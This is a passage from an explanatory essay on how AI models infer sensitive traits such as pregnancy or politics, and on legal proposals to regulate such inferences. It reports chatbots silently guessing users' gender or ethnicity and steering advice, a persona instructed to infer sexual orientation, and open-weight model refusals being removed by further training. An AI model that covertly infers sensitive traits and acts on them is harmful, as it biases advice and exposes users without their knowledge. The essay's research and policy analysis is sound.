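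The analyst could also avoid giving the model the member's record. They could instead ask which products pregnant women buy more often than other people, a general question that a shopkeeper, a journalist or a midwife might ask. With the answer and some rough likelihood ratios, the analyst could use a spreadsheet to calculate each member's probability of being pregnant. The developer would never see any personal data.

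Developers cannot supervise how people use open-weight models on their own computers. Radway and colleagues ran two of Meta's Llama models on a university computing cluster with eight graphics processors, so Meta received none of the requests. Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can train it to refuse such requests and can prohibit certain uses in the license. But anyone who has the model's files can train it further to remove the refusals, and the developer cannot suspend their access.

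### What a chatbot infers about its user

A model can also infer a user's traits without being asked and rely on the result. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues looked for such inferences inside a Llama 2 chatbot. They generated conversations with simulated users whose age, gender, education and socioeconomic status they knew. They then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict each trait from the numbers the model computed internally as it processed each conversation.

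The probes worked well, so the model's internal state contained information about the user. But the model might have been responding only to the clues in the conversation, so the researchers shifted its internal state directly toward the pattern for a different kind of user. The model then answered the same questions differently, which is much stronger evidence that it was adapting to an estimate of the user. The probes might be less accurate in ordinary use, because the simulated users may have fitted stereotypes more closely than real people do.

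Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that displayed the model's estimates beside the conversation and let people change them. The 19 people who tried it generally liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers. The dashboard does not stop the model from inferring traits, but it lets users correct wrong estimates they would otherwise not see.

More recent models also adapt to such clues. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?*, summarize their own research on GPT-5 and other models. A model can infer ethnicity from a user's name and gender from a user's sport, and these inferences then affect its advice. For example, a model is more likely to recommend nursing over medicine to someone who does ballet than to someone who wrestles. The article does not give the size of this effect.

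Training a model to refuse questions about gender would not prevent this, because the user asked only for career advice. The user is also unlikely to discover the guess. If the grocery chain saves "pregnancy: 60%" in a database, a member can ask to see it, but a chatbot may never state its estimate.

Some silent inferences are deliberate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that the hidden instructions for a "romance" persona of the chatbot Grok include one to determine the user's sexual orientation. Grok's developer could stop this inference by deleting that instruction.

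Other deliberate inferences protect the user. OpenAI applies stricter limits on sexual content and romantic roleplay when it knows or predicts that someone is under 18. If it relied only on stated age, a child could avoid the limits by lying. A woman who mentioned morning sickness last week and now asks about painkillers might want the model to consider that she could be pregnant, since some painkillers are unsafe during pregnancy. Blocking every inference about users would also remove these protections.

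### When a system needs the inference to work

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social media platform X, cannot work without estimating people's viewpoints. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and others rate how helpful the notes are. The system is designed to publish notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. X doesn't ask raters about their politics, so the system has to infer their viewpoints from their past ratings.

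X has published the method. In simplified form, the system assumes that

rating ≈ m + a + b + f × g.

Here m is the average rating, a is how generous this rater usually is, and b is how helpful the note is to people regardless of viewpoint. f is the rater's viewpoint and g is the note's slant, so f × g is high when the two match. The system finds the values that best fit all the ratings and publishes notes with a high enough b.

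In the invented example below, 80% of raters lean left and 20% lean right. Ratings run from 0 to 1, the two viewpoints are +1 and −1, and m and a are zero.

| Note | Rating from the left | Rating from the right | Simple average | Score allowing for viewpoint (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases only the left | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Pleases both sides | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The simple average cannot tell the two notes apart. The system can do so only by estimating which side each rater is on.

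X's Community Notes system inferred users' political positions without anyone programming left and right into it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined the system in 13 countries and found that these positions matched those from conventional political surveys. The system picked up political viewpoint because that best predicted which people would agree about a note. X also set the system's parameters so that it would rely mainly on these positions.

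Removing the viewpoint estimate would turn Community Notes into something close to a popularity vote. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that the system breaks European privacy law, and that X must either get participants' informed consent or abandon it. Consent seems practical, because people must sign up before rating notes. The same issue will affect more people as other platforms adopt the idea, and Meta, YouTube and TikTok have all announced or launched versions.

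### Removing one trait from a system

X's "Who to Follow" feature, which suggests accounts, also encodes people's politics but does not need that information in the same way. The feature represents each user as a list of numbers, or a point in a many-dimensional space. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reconstructed how it works from X's published code and data gathered from users. They found a direction in that space that matched users' left-right political positions. As far as they know, X's engineers did not design the system to learn this. It did so because politics affects whom people follow and what they respond to.

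The researchers then removed that direction. The simplest way to do this is to replace each user's list of numbers, x, with

x′ = x − (x · v)v,

where v is an arrow of length 1 pointing along the political direction and x · v is the user's position on it. Afterwards, every user has a position of zero on that scale, while the other information in the list remains. In the test on X, this made the suggested accounts more politically diverse without making them less relevant.

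This is encouraging, but finding the direction required estimates of many users' politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti think a platform could hardly collect these without breaking the GDPR. They suggest instead training the system so that it cannot predict the positions of politicians and parties, which are public. A company that can find the political direction and remove it could also use it to sort users by politics. Even after the company removes the direction, a more complex combination of the remaining numbers may still predict users' politics.

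The method would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model. An account recommender has one task, and the test suggests it can do that task without information about users' politics. A chatbot has to answer questions about elections, religion and pregnancy. If its developer removed the information it uses to recognize pregnancy, the chatbot might no longer be able to help a pregnant user.

### Withholding the training data

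A developer could instead try to keep the relevant knowledge out of the model from the start, but two studies offer mixed evidence on whether this works.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues further trained a language model on statements of the distances between Paris and other cities, with Paris identified only by a code name such as "City 50337". The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

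A person with a map could do something similar, because circles drawn about 340 kilometers from London, 880 from Berlin and 1,050 from Madrid meet near only one large city, Paris. The model had apparently learned the identity of the city because that helped it predict the distances. Deleting every statement of a fact may therefore not prevent a model from learning it if the remaining data implies it. However, the model already knew about Paris and only had to connect the code name to it. The researchers also found that this kind of learning was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

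O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had more success with filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed documents about biological threats from the training data and trained models from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about biological threats, but about as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, including further training on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about these threats. This makes filtering attractive for open-weight models, whose refusals are easier to remove.

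The two results are compatible because Treutlein and colleagues withheld a name but left all the evidence for it, while O'Brien and colleagues removed most of the evidence along with the stated facts. To prevent pregnancy inferences by removing the evidence, a developer would have to delete far more than sentences like "buying unscented lotion suggests pregnancy". A model could work out that ginger tea is a clue from two facts on separate pages, that ginger eases nausea and that nausea is common in early pregnancy.

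Specialist biology is easier to filter than the clues to sensitive traits, because much of the dangerous material is in technical documents with distinctive vocabulary, and few people need it. The clues to sensitive traits are spread across ordinary writing about food, families, work, holidays and places. GPT-4 used some knowledge of Melbourne's traffic to infer from the phrase "hook turn" that a writer lived there. A developer would have to remove a great deal of harmless knowledge to prevent inferences like that. For example, a model without any information about what pregnant women eat could not advise them about food.

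Developers filter some personal information out of training data, as OpenAI did for both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Filtering can stop a model from memorizing a particular person's address or diagnosis, but not from learning general patterns. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that filtering training data alone cannot deal with "nuanced and context-specific harms".

Filtering also doesn't control what people give the model later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was included in the prompt, which is where a search tool would put it. The grocery chain could paste in an article about pregnant women's shopping habits. It could also have the model write a program to find the patterns in the chain's sales records, a kind of analysis retailers did before language models existed.

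## Should the law govern inferences and their uses instead of the data collected?

Developers cannot reliably stop general-purpose models from inferring sensitive traits, so much depends on the rules for organizations that use the models. Lawmakers could limit which purchases a grocery chain records, what it infers from them, or how it uses those inferences. Data minimization mainly limits what the chain records. Several legal scholars want lawmakers to pay more attention to the inferences and their consequences.

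### Judging data by the harm it can do

Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that inference undermines two of privacy law's main tools. One is consent. A company publishes a notice describing the data it collects, and people decide whether to accept. Target's shoppers thought they were revealing only that they bought things like soap and lotion, not that they were pregnant. More detailed notices would not fix this, because models keep finding unexpected connections, and a company writing a notice may not know what it will be able to infer from the data a year later.

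*Data Is What Data Does* (Solove, 2024) calls extra protection for sensitive data "a dead end". A law that covers only stated traits misses the data that serves as a proxy for them, while one that also covers inferable traits applies to nearly all personal data and puts most organizations in breach.

Solove would instead base the strength of protection on the harm and risk that arise when a company collects, uses or transfers the data. A purchase list that a chain uses to award points would need little protection, but the same list would need a lot if an employer used it to look for pregnant applicants. The law could still limit collection, since holding data can itself be risky.

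Solove and Hartzog (2024) add in *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy* that giving individuals more rights over their data is not the answer. In an interview, *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2024), Hartzog argues for a "societal structure model" that would impose substantive duties on companies instead of relying on customers' consent. Maryland's rule that consent cannot justify unnecessary uses of sensitive data already works this way.

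A harm test is difficult to apply because someone has to estimate the harm in advance. If the chain mails baby coupons to 80 members, most will throw them away, but one may live with a relative who would punish her for being pregnant. The average harm looks small, and the chain would probably make the estimate itself, even though it profits from the mailing. A list of sensitive traits is crude, but a company can check it before acting.

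### What a company would have to justify

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose more specific duties for companies in Europe. They observe that the GDPR's rules on minimization, purpose and accuracy seem to apply only to the data that goes into an analysis, and that companies can define their purposes broadly. People therefore have some control over the data a company holds, but very little over how the company evaluates them.

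The proposed right would cover "high-risk inferences". An inference would qualify if it invades someone's privacy or damages their reputation, or is likely to do so. It would also qualify if it is a prediction or opinion that is hard to verify and a company uses it for an important decision, such as whether to offer a loan. Wachter and Mittelstadt leave open whether lawmakers should require both conditions instead of either one. Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, the right would also apply when a person makes the final decision.

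Before making high-risk inferences on a large scale, a company would have to explain:

- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the company's purpose
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

A company would also have to disclose how far it relies on proxies for sensitive traits, and any counterintuitive links it draws, such as one between how someone clicks and their creditworthiness. Small trials would be exempt, because companies must experiment to find out whether a method works. The Oxford Internet Institute's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2018), a short summary of the proposal, also calls for minimum standards for testing methods before and after a company starts using them.

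Afterwards, a person could challenge the inference and supply more information. They could challenge even a prediction that nobody can yet disprove, such as that they will default on a loan within five years. They could argue that the company used irrelevant or incomplete data, but the company would not have to revise its prediction.

Germany had similar rules for credit scoring under a law dating from 2010 that is no longer in force. Companies had to use scientifically sound methods and relevant, lawfully obtained data. They could not base a prediction solely on someone's address, and had to tell people if they used addresses at all.

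The grocery chain's pregnancy score would qualify as high-risk because it is invasive, even though choosing coupons is not an important decision. The chain would have to disclose that it treats lotion, ginger tea, magnesium and decaffeinated coffee as signs of pregnancy. It would also have to show how reliable the score is. Of the 80 members the score flags, 32 are not pregnant, and the proposal does not settle whether that is reliable enough for a coupon. Raising the score's accuracy from 60% to 95% would make it more reliable but also more invasive, so the acceptability requirement matters more here than the accuracy requirement.

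Challenging the score has a drawback too, because a member who writes to say that she is not pregnant, or that she has had a miscarriage, gives the chain information she may never have wanted it to have.

Companies could also resist disclosure by claiming that their methods are trade secrets, although the EU's Court of Justice weakened that defense in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling. Small businesses might struggle with the paperwork. According to CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), the GDPR's largely fixed compliance costs fall disproportionately on smaller firms. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla helped support the report and have an interest in lighter rules, but a corner shop would plausibly find it harder than a supermarket to document a model's reliability.

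### When the evidence comes from other people

Wachter and Mittelstadt would give rights to the person an inference is about, but the patterns used to make that inference come from other people's data. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, argues that privacy protections based on individual control can no longer work for this reason.

Suppose 9,000 of the chain's 10,000 members let it study their purchases and the other 1,000 refuse. The chain can still learn from the 9,000 what pregnant women buy. The refusals protect the 1,000 only if the chain is also forbidden to apply that pattern to their purchases.

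Solow-Niederman recommends looking at three parties: organizations that collect data, organizations that process it to draw inferences, and the people affected. Current law does not account for how much collectors and processors depend on each other. For example, a grocery chain may have the purchase records and an AI company the model, so neither can draw the inferences alone. Lawmakers could regulate the transfer between them, such as by requiring a contract that forbids sensitive inferences. Transfers also leave records that a regulator can inspect. However, a chain that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not need to transfer anything.

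Some systems affect people without identifying them. Wachter and Mittelstadt mention a shopping cart that suggests products based only on what is in it and how fast the customer pushes it. Rights over personal data may not apply, because the cart doesn't identify the customer. But it could still reveal a customer's pregnancy to her mother by suggesting prenatal vitamins while they shop together.

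### Whether information fits its setting

Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy scholar at Cornell Tech, developed a theory called contextual integrity, which treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, not as secrecy. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the terms of sharing, such as confidentiality or payment. Changing any of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. For example, a company that records the contents of someone's shopping cart on ten trips affects her privacy differently from ten people who each see her cart on a different day.

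Nissenbaum illustrates inference with a story told by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. At a party, a priest mentions that the first person who confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another guest later says that he was the first person to confess to the priest. Anyone who hears both statements can infer who the murderer is, though neither statement identifies him alone.

Nissenbaum argues that permission to use data does not automatically cover what a company infers from it, though companies often assume it does. In her view, a chain allowed to analyze vitamin and lotion purchases is not necessarily allowed to infer who is pregnant, because information about pregnancy has its own norms, however a company obtains it. What purchases reveal might also justify tighter limits on the purchase data. Her theory of contextual integrity can therefore support collecting less data, although it differs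 from data minimization.

A flow of information that breaks an established norm may still be acceptable. Nissenbaum would consider the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. For instance, doctors may report an infectious disease against a patient's wishes because this protects other people's health.

In the grocery example, the member gives the chain her purchase data in exchange for points. A woman usually tells her doctor and people she chooses about an early pregnancy. She would not expect a grocery chain to know, and selling more diapers is a weak reason for it to find out. A pharmacist in the same store would have a better reason to use the estimate if it were to warn her about a painkiller that is unsafe in pregnancy.

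The theory is harder to apply when a system does not use a recognizable concept. Nissenbaum notes that machine learning can sort people for different treatment without naming what they have in common. If the chain's model only learns which members respond to diaper coupons, it produces no "pregnancy" entry to which the usual norms could apply. Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded that the theory should also consider how a recipient uses information, partly because companies can acquire data by buying each other.

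In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis warns that the theory would favor companies if courts adopted it. A judge considering a new technology would first look for a similar older setting, then ask whether any departure from that setting's norms serves a worthwhile purpose. For example, a search engine resembles a public library, which keeps borrowing records confidential, but the search company could argue that sharing users' search histories helps those users with their research. Both steps leave room for argument, which helps large companies because they have more money and courtroom experience than the individuals who sue them.

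Diamantis does not claim that another theory would do better. A harm test has a similar weakness, since the grocery chain could also hire experts to testify that its coupons are harmless.

### What ChatGPT users accept

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied how 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States reacted to inferences about themselves. They built a tool that extracted facts from each user's messages in their exported chat history, then used those facts to infer things the user had not stated about their identity, personality, interests, behavior, relationships and goals.

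Each participant chose one inference from each of these six categories, and the tool added the remaining inference it ranked most sensitive. One participant was missing an inference, which left 215 in total. Participants rated each inference on several five-point scales, then discussed who should have access to it.

The 18 participants considered 77% of the inferences accurate and were generally comfortable with them, giving an average comfort rating of 4.0. However, 14 participants were uncomfortable with at least one. People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that also surprised them. These 23 inferences had an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. One participant reacted to an inference that she might be socially isolated by saying, "Oh, my God, it knows."

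Participants did not always welcome accurate inferences. They thought 23 of the 166 they considered accurate were not useful for the system to know. A participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work, for example, saw no need for it to remember family matters. Mistakes also caused discomfort, as when the tool treated a detail in a pasted job description as a fact about the user.

Comfort also varied with who used the inference and for what purpose. Average comfort was 3.8 when the AI company used an inference to improve later conversations, 2.6 when advertisers used it to choose advertisements, and 2.3 when outside tools used it to act for the user. This is consistent with contextual integrity, because the information was the same in each case. But each question paired a recipient with a particular use, so the results do not show whether people objected to the recipient or to the use.

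Participants wanted to correct or delete wrong inferences, stop accurate ones from reaching other companies, and have some expire after a task. They also wanted to approve any sharing with third parties. They used the messages behind each inference to decide what to correct or restrict. Monteiro and colleagues therefore recommend separate controls for making, keeping and sharing inferences, but warn that asking for permission too often would burden users.

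The study's 18 participants, most of them very familiar with AI, cannot represent the public. People who let researchers' software analyze their chat history may also be unusually relaxed about inference. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so the study does not show what ChatGPT itself infers about its users.

### Why limit collection as well?

Rules about inferences and their uses work only if someone can detect a violation. The chain's analyst could calculate a pregnancy score, use it to choose coupons and delete it the same afternoon, and a model could act on an estimate without storing it. A commenter on Schneier's *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (2026), a blog post about Solove's proposals, asked how anyone could formally audit the inferences of an autonomous AI system.

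Stored data is easier to check than inferences. An inspector can see whether the chain's database lists individual products, and whether it still holds records the chain should have deleted after 90 days. The chain could hide a copy, but it would have to do so deliberately, and several employees might have to keep quiet. Limits on collection also protect people from thieves and other outsiders who would ignore a rule about inferences.

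Inspectors can test for some uses as well. Suppose an inspector opens 200 loyalty accounts and buys the same groceries with each, but adds the four products to the purchases on 100 of them. If 90 of those 100 accounts then receive diaper coupons, compared with 5 of the others, the chain's system is treating these products as signs of pregnancy, whether or not it records a score. This test suits automated systems that apply the same rules to thousands of people, but it would not catch an employer who asks a chatbot about one job applicant.

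Collection can also cause harm by itself. An essay in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Big Data and Privacy Paper Collection* (2021) describes surveillance in its title as "a De Facto Privacy Harm". Someone who knows that a shop records every purchase may avoid buying a pregnancy test there, even if nobody analyzes the records.

Few scholars who favor rules on inference would give up limits on collection. Solove's harm test applies to collection as well as use, and Wachter and Mittelstadt believe companies should never collect sensitive data without explicit consent. Monteiro and colleagues present user controls as a complement to minimization.

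### The industry case for flexibility

CIPL argues for a looser reading of minimization. Companies fund CIPL, and it is part of a law firm that advises businesses, so it has an interest in the outcome. It mainly argues that developers often cannot tell at the start which data a model will need. It also points out that too little data can make a model unfair or inaccurate.

CIPL's *Rethinking Sensitive Data in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that some AI systems need sensitive data for more than checking bias. A self-driving car can protect a pedestrian better if it recognizes that the person uses a wheelchair, but it cannot ask for consent to process that health information. CIPL therefore wants lawmakers to regulate sensitive uses of data instead of sensitive categories. It shares Solove's objection to the categories, but its main concern is that they prevent companies from using data.

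CIPL suggests five steps for companies to decide what data is necessary. A company would define its purpose and how it will measure success, consider less intrusive methods, show that it needs the chosen amount of data, limit how long it keeps the data, and make someone responsible for reviewing these decisions. CIPL also concedes that holding less data, and less sensitive data, significantly reduces exposure to breaches.

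This process would make a careless company think harder, but it might not protect the grocery chain's members. If the chain measures success by how many coupons members use, and the magnesium purchase helps predict that, the test supports keeping the record. CIPL's suggested questions don't cover what else someone could infer from the data. Adding that question would help, especially if an outside reviewer checked the answer.

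### The proposals compared

Most of these proposals place duties on the company that uses a model. A Tech Policy Press opinion article, *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, also proposes regulating a model's ability to make sensitive inferences, partly through enforceable impact assessments. Developers might then have to test for such inferences before releasing a model.

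The tables apply each proposal in its simplest form. Some proposals don't specify how they would be enforced, so the entries on detection describe what a regulator could plausibly do.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Who has the duty | How someone could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits on collection | Data a company gathers and keeps | Company holding the data | Inspect databases and deletion records |
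| Harm and risk (Solove) | Risky collection, use and transfer | Company holding or using the data | Investigate complaints and test automated systems |
| Reasonable inferences (Wachter and Mittelstadt) | High-risk inferences without a good justification | Company making or using the inference | Check the justification; hear individual challenges |
| Rules on transfers (based on Solow-Niederman) | Passing data to organizations that analyze it | Collector and processor | Inspect contracts and transfer records |
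| Contextual integrity (Nissenbaum) | Flows that do not fit their setting | Sender and recipient | Trace who received what, and on what terms |
| Flexible minimization (CIPL) | Data the stated purpose does not need | Company, which assesses itself | Review the company's own assessment |
| User controls (Monteiro and colleagues) | Keeping or sharing inferences a user rejects | AI company provides the controls; user makes the choices | User inspects inferences and the evidence for them |
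| Rules on capabilities (Tech Policy Press) | A model's power to make sensitive inferences | Model developer | Test the model |

| Proposal | Grocery loyalty record | Dossier compiled from public sources |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits on collection | Chain keeps the points total but not the products | Source pages stay online; an organization must justify gathering them |
| Harm and risk | Points need little protection; a pregnancy mailing needs more | Strict rules for an employer, lighter ones for someone researching themselves |
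| Reasonable inferences | Chain must justify the score, and members can challenge it | Covers large-scale profiling, but a single dossier might escape |
| Rules on transfers | Limits sending purchase lists to an outside AI company | Could bind data brokers, but not an agent reading open web pages |
| Contextual integrity | Points are acceptable; the pregnancy score probably is not | Public pages can still form an improper dossier |
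| Flexible minimization | Chain can keep products that improve its coupons | Acceptable if a legitimate purpose requires it |
| User controls | Member can reject the score if the chain shows it to her | No help unless the compiler tells the person |
| Rules on capabilities | Model may refuse, but the chain can use ordinary statistics | Could restrict commercial agents, but hardly open-weight ones |

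The dossier is harder for every proposal to address than the grocery chain. The chain is a known company that treats thousands of members the same way, so a regulator knows where to look. A jealous partner could buy a dossier for about $100 and read it once, and most privacy laws are aimed at organizations, not individuals.

For an employer, a rule about use is more practical than a rule about collection. The US ban on pregnancy discrimination in hiring applies whether the information comes from a dossier, a grocery record or gossip. But a rejected applicant would still need evidence that the employer had seen the information and acted on it. Requiring employers to tell applicants about any background search, and to keep a copy of the results, would help her start gathering that evidence.
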